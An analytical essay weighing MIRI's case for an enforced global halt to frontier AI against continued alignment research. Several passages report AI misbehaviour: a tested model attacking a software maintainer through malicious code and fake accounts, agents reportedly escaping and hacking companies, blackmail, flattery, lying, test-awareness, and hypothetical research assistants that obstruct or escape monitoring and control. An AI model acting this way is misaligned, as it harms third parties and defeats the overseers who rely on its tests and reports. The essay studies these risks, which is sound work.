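# The case for an enforced, indefinite global halt to frontier AI instead of more alignment research

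## What the proposal is and the ideas it rests on

Under the proposed global halt to frontier AI (the most capable general models of the day), governments would forbid anyone to develop more capable general-purpose AI. They would enforce the ban on companies and on each other, and lift it only when people know how to build much more powerful systems safely. The plan comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers think the AI industry could build a machine far more able than any human within years, and they expect that machine to kill everyone. In MIRI's version, the public keeps the models it already has, and companies may continue to build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

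The two best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI spent some two decades on the technical problem of making superhuman AI safe, and turned to governments after concluding that the field was nowhere near a solution. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, dates MIRI's public loss of hope to 1 April 2022, when Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that its new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve the problem or even try very hard.

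The campaign has produced four main texts since then. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs in an article for TIME on 29 March 2023, days after an open letter had asked for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published an example treaty, the MIRI draft agreement, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They say that during that year AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and hacked other companies.

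### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of numbers called weights, or parameters, and a fixed scheme of arithmetic that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. It has hundreds of billions of weights, sometimes trillions, and nobody chooses their values. They start out random, so the model at first produces gibberish. A program then runs a passage of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. It adjusts all the weights slightly in the better direction and moves on to the next passage.

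After training on trillions of words, the model predicts text very well, which takes a good deal of knowledge and some ability to reason. Developers then train it on narrower material, reinforcing answers that human raters prefer and solutions to mathematical or programming tasks that a computer can check. This whole computation is called the training run. Using the finished model, with its weights fixed, is called inference, and it takes far less computing power per task than training did.

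The usual measure of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it takes. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of words (strictly, word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and ten trillion words of data therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the first of them GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement.

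Advocates of a halt talk so much about chips because training runs of that size require physical equipment that a government could look for. The standard unit in their proposals is the Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. At that rate, one H100 would take about 300 years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand of them, working at half their peak speed, would take a little over three weeks. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so a frontier developer needs a great deal of money, as well as a large building with a large power supply. The chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

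AI capability grows through better methods as well as more chips and data. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²³ FLOP in a little more than four years. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. A cap on the size of training runs would therefore hold capability down only for a time, unless the cap were also lowered or the research restricted.

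### Superintelligence, alignment and "grown" models

The advocates fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Today's models do not meet that definition, though they far outdo people at some tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about the human level across cognitive tasks, would probably come earlier, and many researchers expect the step from AGI to ASI to be short.

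Their reason dates from the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design an even better machine, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". jefftk (2026) quotes the passage in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, including Good's claim that the first such machine is the last invention people need to make, *provided* it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

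MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a long introduction to the institute's position, defines alignment as the set of technical problems involved in reliably directing a superintelligent AI at the objectives its makers intend. One problem is choosing a goal that would still be safe when something very powerful pursued it. Another, which MIRI considers more basic and further from being solved, is getting any chosen goal into the system at all.

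That difficulty follows from how training works. MIRI describes modern AIs as "grown", not designed. An engineer who designs a bridge can say what each beam is for, but one who trains a model writes only the procedure that adjusts the weights, and for the most part cannot read the weights themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found the field, told an interviewer that writing the learning algorithm is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". When the algorithm is applied to data, he said, it produces complicated networks that do things well, in ways their makers do not really understand. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in the weights that corresponds to a topic, and strengthen or weaken it, but they cannot write a goal into a model. Instead, they reinforce good behaviour in training and hope that whatever produced it there will produce it elsewhere.

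Good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of safety for a trained system than for a machine whose workings the builders could inspect, and this limit matters more as the system becomes more capable. But a trained system is not necessarily dangerous just because nobody designed its workings, since dog breeders did not design the dog's brain either.

### The argument for a halt

Set out in steps, the advocates' case runs as follows.

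1. Superintelligence may come soon.
2. If anyone builds it with methods like the present ones, it will almost certainly kill everyone.
3. Alignment research will not change that in time.
4. It makes no difference who builds it: a single builder anywhere is enough.
5. Therefore governments must stop everyone, by force if need be, until the problem is solved.

MIRI gives only a broad range for when superintelligence might arrive. In its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI says it would not be surprised if superintelligence came in two years or in five, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. Recent forecasts fall at the early end of that range. After the evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median date at perhaps early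 2028 if nobody slows development. Yudkowsky is impatient with such estimates and thinks the danger calls for action whatever the date. The date still matters to the argument because it determines how long alignment researchers have. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 can accept everything MIRI says about its dangers and still hope that researchers will solve alignment first.

The advocates' boldest claim is their forecast of extinction. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance above 90 percent unless governments intervene soon and forcefully. They argue that training will produce a system with goals other than the intended ones, that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, and that humans both use resources and interfere. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky considers the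 conclusion about as certain as the fact that rocks fall off cliffs. Even sympathetic readers tend to be less certain. In *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the book's thesis that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, but would put a "probably" before "dies". Less sympathetic readers reject the forecast altogether. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom wennerberg (2026) discusses in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, calls such scenarios a science-fiction storyline that serves to hype AI companies' products.

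Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast applies only to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. MIRI expects that safe ways of building it exist in principle, so the proposal is to halt development rather than give it up permanently. Much therefore depends on how long it would take to find a safe way, and MIRI guesses that the search could occupy several generations of researchers.

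The proposed ban is global because MIRI believes that a single builder anywhere would endanger everyone. It argues that a country could not use a superintelligence nobody can direct against others, as it could most weapons. MIRI calls such a system a "global suicide bomb", as deadly to the country that builds it as to that country's enemies. If so, helping the right country win the race is pointless, and stopping only the cautious countries achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would work only until another developer caught up, probably a couple of years later.

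Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. It also requires that states can bring about such a halt and maintain it, and that the attempt would not lead to something comparably bad, such as a nuclear war or a secret project run by the least careful government. Scher and colleagues concede part of this when they write that the political will does not yet exist and that the agreement might fail. The following sections concentrate on the claim that research will be too late and the unstated claim that a halt can work. They return to the forecasts of early arrival and of extinction where either claim depends on them.

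### Support from people who expect less

Many people who want superintelligence banned do not share MIRI's near-certainty, and the draft agreement does not rely on it. Scher and colleagues think alignment is badly off course, but they base their case for a treaty on a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, which they take to be a common expert estimate. In a 2023 survey of researchers from the main AI conferences, 38 percent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more, assuming someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear power regulators impose strict measures against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly.

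A public statement of October 2025 required still less agreement about the odds. Its tens of thousands of signers called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who leads the campaign group ControlAI, likewise urged governments to act before another warning shot. Some people may favour a halt without worrying about alignment, because it would also hold off mass unemployment or the concentration of power in whoever controls the strongest systems.

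People who think the danger is high do not always advocate an indefinite halt, though. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November 2026 that developing AI as fast as possible would mean "something like a coin flip" on an AI takeover, according to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026). He wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, *Quickly, There's No Time* reports (Mowshowitz, 2026). Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and he leads alignment work at Anthropic, one of the companies in the AI race.

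Such positions can be consistent, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose development with the best available precautions carries a probability p of extinction, and an attempted halt carries a probability h, which is above zero because the halt may fail. The halt is worthwhile if (p − h) multiplied by the loss from extinction outweighs the halt's drawbacks. If p is 0.9, even an unreliable halt with h at 0.4 lowers the chance of extinction by 50 percentage points. If p is 0.1, no halt can lower it by more than 10 points, which is still an enormous reduction, but other options may now be better. If a five-year pause spent on research would cut the risk from 10 percent to 2, an indefinite halt could improve on the pause by at most 2 percentage points, and that gain would have to justify decades of forgone benefits. If five years of research would achieve almost nothing, the pause would only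 postpone the danger, and the case for an indefinite halt would be nearly as strong as if the pause were not an option.

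## Judging whether alignment research can succeed in time

Informed people disagree widely about how much a few more years of alignment research would achieve. MIRI's leaders expect very little from it. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who wrote a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, thinks researchers could accomplish a good deal with AI's help, and has put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 percent. In August 2023, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, put the probability of an extinction-level catastrophe between 10 and 90 percent, a range that lies between MacAskill's estimate and MIRI's.

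MIRI expects alignment research to come too late for four reasons: developers get only one try, they have no theory to guide them, capabilities are advancing faster than the research, and nobody can reliably recognise a plan that would work. These reasons vary in strength, and some depend on others.

### Only one try

MIRI argues that developers of superintelligence would have to solve many alignment problems on "the first critical try". Engineers usually build something, find out how it breaks, and change the design. According to MIRI, this will not work for superintelligence, because these problems do not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, and the first system strong enough to reveal them may also be strong enough to kill everyone.

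Developers test their models heavily, but no test gives a model a real opportunity to take over the world. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a common rule of thumb is that its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For a million tests, that is about three in a million. But this limit applies only to situations like those in the tests. MIRI compares such testing to judging whether people would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game when they know someone is watching. A model with goals its developers did not intend would have good reason to behave well until a real opportunity came. If it did, it would pass the same tests as a safe model.

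In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) deny that a sharp line separates AI systems that people can test safely from those they cannot. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company that critics say will help destroy the world. They point to a long continuum between an agent with no power and one that could easily conquer the world, with Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since it would be hard to shut down but could not easily wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through that middle range too, which would give people time to see problems and correct them. Kraus likewise complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a sharp divide.

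Defenders of the book answer with a story about a general who receives one new soldier a day. Eventually a coup becomes possible, and the general's loyalty until then is poor evidence of what he will do next. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks gradual growth removes the problem, but the general's earlier record still has some value, because a disloyal general with half an army might attempt a coup too soon or accidentally reveal his plans. How much people can learn beforehand depends on how AI systems behave when they have *some* power to do harm, and by the end of 2026 there was evidence about that.

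In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the institute's replays of the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, and they said more often that they were being tested.

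MIRI warns that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. A model that condemns an attack and then carries it out fits that warning well. But the institute found the behaviour, and later models showed less of it, which is how Barnett and colleagues expect safety to improve. The newer models also recognised tests more often, so testers cannot tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test.

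Kraus also objects that the book sometimes assumes society will drift into superintelligence without reacting to the danger. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since described new dangers from the acceleration of AI progress, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. The critics can fairly count that as an early sign of the reaction they expect. But a call for caution does not make testing safe. If OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet and hacked other companies, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien say they did, then developers already have trouble containing systems well short of superintelligence.

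### A craft without a theory

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field to alchemy. Alchemists had some recipes that worked, but no theory for predicting what a new one would do. Developers likewise cannot work out from a training method what the resulting model will pursue, and MIRI quotes researchers at the leading companies who admit how little they know about the networks themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of these networks, agreed, and thought it absurd to conclude from some progress that researchers had the problem under control.

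MIRI also expects training to go wrong by producing systems that pursue proxies, meaning things that coincided with the training target during training. Its main example is natural selection, which favoured humans who passed on their genes and produced a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste served humans well until the invention of junk food. Rewarding models for answers that human raters prefer already produces some flattery. MIRI expects this method to break down completely once models propose plans and inventions that the raters are not clever enough to judge.

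Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution is the wrong comparison because training gives much finer control. Training adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour, while natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. They prefer to compare training with upbringing, since a person raised where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will very likely think so too. Paul Christiano would rather compare it with animal breeding. He thinks that if careful, friendly people bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, the method might fail only at ability levels very far beyond those of present humans.

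These replies seriously weaken the analogy. MIRI's defenders say they never rested their whole case on it, and that evolution merely illustrates how loose the link can be between what a process selects for and what the resulting mind wants. The moneylending example is also less reassuring than it seems, since whole societies gave up their objection to interest when banking became useful enough. What people learn can be very predictable under one set of conditions and still not last when their options change.

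Barnett and colleagues make the more serious charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misconduct, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and extreme flattery by ChatGPT, as signs that AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues find all six thoroughly human. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use these models every day, in situations that never came up in training, without catching them plotting to kill everyone. If bad behaviour confirms the theory and good behaviour is almost no evidence either way, it is hard to see what could count against it.

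That is a fair criticism of how the book handles evidence, and it is a reason to avoid near-certainty, but it gives less reason to think developers will succeed. If we cannot predict what goals a new model will have, we also cannot predict that it will be safe. Scher and colleagues point out that developers had not solved much easier problems by late 2025. Users could still get models to produce forbidden material fairly easily, and models still cheated on tasks and lied to users despite their developers' best efforts.

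However, a field can make a lot of progress without a theory. Barnett and colleagues note that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone discovering a key to alignment. OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong, and patched it. The lack of a theory is decisive only if developers reach a point where they can no longer fix a failure after it happens, so the comparison with alchemy depends on the argument that they get only one try.

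### Which research is faster

Even a primitive science can succeed if it has long enough. Suppose that alignment would take A years at today's pace of research, and that superintelligence would take T years. AI tools then multiply the speed of alignment research by s and the speed of capabilities research by c. Alignment comes first only if

A / s < T / c, which is the same as s / c > A / T.

If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, both finish sooner but in the same order. If alignment needed three years and superintelligence were four years away, alignment could still finish first even if AI sped it up slightly less than capabilities. If alignment needed forty years, AI would have to speed it up more than ten times as much as capabilities. If it needed several generations, as MIRI guesses, the ratio would have to be even larger.

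Two reports from November 2026 give some idea of c. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

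OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finished research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need for them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Results also varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

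Neither report gives a value for s. Some alignment research resembles the work that agents already do well, such as measuring how often a monitoring program catches sabotage that researchers have planted. Other parts involve questions that no quick experiment can settle, such as whether a training method would still work on a much more capable system, and it is hard to train or check an AI on such questions. If AI is most useful where success is easy to measure, s will probably lag behind c. An AI company could offset some of that lag by giving alignment researchers more of its chips and its best agents, provided that their work did not also speed up capabilities.

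MacAskill also expects a great acceleration. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, developers will make three to five years' worth of progress in one year, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent probability to a much larger jump. He considers this acceleration the key challenge and wants to slow it, so here he and MIRI differ mainly about the size of A. The November figures do not settle that disagreement, but they make it harder to count on a large T. The advocates' argument about speed was stronger at the end of 2026 than when their book came out.

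### Recognising a plan that would work

More money and more people would also raise s. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would save us, because someone would have to decide which ideas to pursue. The person in charge would need to find the few experts who can recognise a non-lethal proposal, among many people with strong incentives to exaggerate, to themselves and to regulators, how promising their own ideas are. Those experts would then need the authority to reject every proposal if all of them were bad. MIRI thinks there are not enough such people. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares go further, saying that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right, which Kraus considers a rather bold claim.

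The claim that nobody could tell a sound alignment solution from an unsound one is too bold. If it were true, Yudkowsky and Soares would have no grounds for rejecting the present proposals, and nobody would ever know when to lift a halt. The history that MIRI cites is evidence of weak commitment to alignment research, but it does not show that researchers would have failed to recognise a solution. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to align superintelligence and acknowledged that its current techniques would not scale to that level. Ten months later it disbanded the team after a wave of resignations, and Leike accused the company of cutting corners on safety and denying the team the resources it needed.

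There is better support for the more modest claim that people find it much easier to spot a bad safety argument than to confirm a good one. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

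It is encouraging that competent outsiders could say what was wrong with a safety case, because a field that can reject weak arguments can improve. But METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic should worry anyone relying on alignment research to succeed in time. If the models are safe mainly because they cannot do very much, that safety disappears as Anthropic makes them more capable.

### Having AI do the research

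The most promising way to make alignment research succeed in time is to have AI do most of it. A since-disbanded OpenAI team had that aim, and Scher and colleagues describe it as a key focus of Anthropic's alignment scientists. Automating the research would ease the shortage of time, and perhaps the shortage of good ideas.

Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may be too weak to solve the alignment of superintelligence quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them brings more of the danger that the research is meant to remove. In either case, developers would need the systems to be aligned already, or would need to get useful work out of misaligned ones by restricting and monitoring them, an approach called AI control. Scher and colleagues think each of these is unlikely at first sight, and that developers would struggle to justify confidence in either.

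People who share MIRI's view expect a slightly superhuman research assistant to fail in one of four ways. It may admit that it is stumped. It may realize that helping is against its interests, and obstruct the work or try to escape. It may be confidently wrong and mislead its users, or it may obviously get nowhere. Obstruction is the most frightening of these, but honest, confident error may be more likely, and better motives would not prevent it.

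The dilemma holds only if no system is both able enough to help and safe enough to use. Kraus finds it hard to rule out that near-future systems will produce useful insights while being aligned enough not to murder people. MacAskill's main complaint about the book is that it skips this stage. He would ask whether humans can align or control a system slightly below AGI, then whether they and that system can align AGI, and so on upwards, rather than whether humans can align a strong superintelligence. In that sequence, humans never face a system enormously more capable than everything on their side.

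The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has defended a similar idea in a series of essays. He describes a safety feedback loop, in which AI helps to improve safety, alongside the familiar loop in which AI helps to improve capabilities. He also sets a lower bar for solving alignment than MIRI's language often suggests. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* adopts a definition that does not require AI systems to have perfect motives, or developers to be able to move on safely to still more powerful systems or keep up with extremely reckless competitors. Developers may also give up some of the benefits of superintelligence for the sake of safety. On this view, the first AI systems that do alignment research can fall short of solving alignment for good, as long as they work honestly on the tasks people give them, under supervision, and leave the next generation safer than it would otherwise have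 been.

How far such a process can go depends on how reliable each step is. Suppose it takes ten generations of AI to reach superintelligence, and each has a 95 percent chance of being free of any fatal flaw. The probability of getting through all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. With 99 percent at each step, it is about 90 percent. These estimates are too low if people can catch and repair the mistakes of earlier generations, and too high if checking gets harder as the systems become more capable than the people and programs that check them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the last steps to be the worst, because methods that worked on systems too weak to kill anyone would then have to work on one that could. Some sceptics also doubt that Carlsmith's two loops are evenly matched. They think that under commercial pressure, each advance in capabilities leaves safety research further behind.

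OpenAI has announced that it reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. This is reassuring for anyone hoping to supervise automated research, since people still direct the work, but it also means that the supervisors' time limits how much extra research AI can provide. If the agents finish more and more tasks alone, as they did between March and October, that limit loosens, but people may also end up checking less. Cheap monitoring models could take over some of the checking, as Kraus suggests, by reading everything a research system writes and stores in memory. Somebody would then have to establish that the monitors were trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares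 add that seeing a problem in a system is different from knowing how to fix it.

Scher and colleagues say automated alignment research might work if companies had a detailed plan, which none had published by late 2025, and acted with much more caution than the field shows today. But they object to staking everyone's life on it, which they call "an irresponsible gamble". The 2026 evidence mostly supports what they say about caution, but it doesn't settle whether a careful developer with several years to spare could make the method work.

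### How much failure the case for a halt requires

MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that all present work will prove insufficient, even with help from near-AGI systems and extra time gained through control measures. Nobody has given a good answer. The argument that developers get only one try shows that their tests will leave serious doubt, but not how likely the worst outcome is. The argument about speed depends on A, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. Together with the incidents and assessments of 2026, the four reasons justify thinking that research at its present pace will probably not be finished in time, but they do not make failure as certain as MIRI believes.

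The case for a halt does not depend on that certainty, or on research being worthless. MIRI's defenders say they regard current work as insufficient but not irrelevant. A halt lengthens T and leaves A unchanged, so it helps only if A is finite, meaning that researchers would eventually succeed. Someone who believed that alignment research could never achieve anything would have to argue for a permanent ban. People can therefore consistently support both a halt and alignment research, and every useful result makes a halt more worthwhile because it brings the end of the halt nearer.

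Scher and colleagues base their treaty on the mild claim that success is "far from guaranteed", and some of the book's harshest critics accept something close to that. In *More Was Possible*, Collier finds the book significantly less coherent than its authors' earlier writings, but she has also said that she would agree with a book arguing that there is an unacceptably high chance we might all die. She objects to the claim that nothing anyone now plans could possibly work.

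Someone can accept the milder claim without supporting a halt. MacAskill thinks the option of slowing AI down would be extremely valuable, and would combine it with many technical and political measures that each reduce the risk somewhat. That is sensible if alignment will take years and AI can do much of the work. If it will take decades, a modest slowdown will end before the problem is solved. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they want an agreement that could last for decades and that world leaders could end earlier if alignment turns out to be easier than feared.

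## Judging whether safety research at AI companies speeds the race

A year of alignment research could bring a solution one year closer and still do harm, if it also brought superintelligence two years closer. Critics of the AI companies think the industry's safety work has had this sort of effect. They say that safety techniques made models good enough to sell, that people worried about AI founded some of the leading companies, that safety teams make those companies look trustworthy enough to leave alone, and that cautious researchers end up doing capabilities work. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some have much more than others.

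### Making models good enough to sell

The critics' standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to train systems towards goals that nobody can write as a formula. People compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict which output they will prefer, and training steers the model towards outputs this network scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with the same method, came out that November and set off a commercial race.

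To confirm the charge, critics would have to show both that the method made products succeed and that capabilities researchers would not soon have found a substitute. The first is hard to deny, but the second is doubtful because OpenAI got some of the improvement just by training the model on example answers that people had written, which any company trying to sell a chatbot might have tried. My best guess is that without the method, successful products would have arrived months later rather than many years later, but nobody can test this.

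 ChatGPT also alarmed people: the open letter that asked for a six-month pause came out only four months later.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested a related suspicion that developers can pass off ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They put 26 chat models' scores on a dozen capability tests on a common scale, then found the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, became each model's capabilities score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, with all benchmarks scored so that higher meant safer.

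| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding bias in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
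| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40 percent as low. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability and training computation.

These figures show that a company could report better results on several safety benchmarks just by training a larger model. They do not show that safety research made models more capable, which the charge of speeding the race depends on. The negative figures reflect problems that worsened with capability, since the more capable models flattered users more and knew more about weapons. The models in the sample are more than two years old, and newer models recognise tests more often. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills (2026)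 in *Scoop* that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

### Founders who start another competitor

OpenAI began with a commitment to transparency and to benefiting humanity, then took billions of dollars from Microsoft and stopped publishing its technology, according to Futurism. Seven of its employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, though some former employees also mention personal conflicts. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 staff. Its public offering in November 2026 raised over $81 billion, the most in history, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

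So worry about OpenAI did lead to another very large AI company, Anthropic. The charge holds only if Anthropic also made the whole field faster. Some of its founders had scaled up GPT-3 at OpenAI and might well have kept scaling up models there. The split plausibly added more investment and one more rival for everyone to fear. Internal records of companies moving a release forward because of Anthropic would be good evidence, but little of that kind is public. Coxon did describe what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

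### Credibility and the demand for regulation

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

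Some campaigners for a stop saw scaling policies as an obstacle from the start. Leahy and Gabe wrote that people had often told them that most of the safety community opposed stopping because there was apparently an acceptable way to continue. They accused safety researchers of lying about what they privately wanted. Readers objected that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, and that many researchers might not want a stop at all. Christiano, whom Leahy and Gabe criticised for silence, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a long, enforced global pause could reduce risk significantly if the world were united behind that goal. Leahy and Gabe's complaint is decent evidence that people used scaling policies to argue against a stop, but it does not show that any government would otherwise have imposed one.

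Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. In that case, the promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

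Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives his own reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He does not believe any frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy. He also says the old policy distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed it, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. These ties mean he is not a neutral source, but they also make his admission that a safety rule put pressure on safety judgments more credible.

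The change supports the critics on one important point, because anyone who treated the pledge as a substitute for law would have lost that protection after two and a half years, before it had ever stopped a training run. Karnofsky more or less agrees, since he thinks governments cannot leave the matter to companies.

The effect of scaling policies on law has been mixed. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. The voluntary policies helped to shape these laws. But Karnofsky says that regulation has not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in given circumstances. He finds that governments much more readily require what companies already do. If so, voluntary practice sets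 a minimum for regulation but also makes it hard to require much more.

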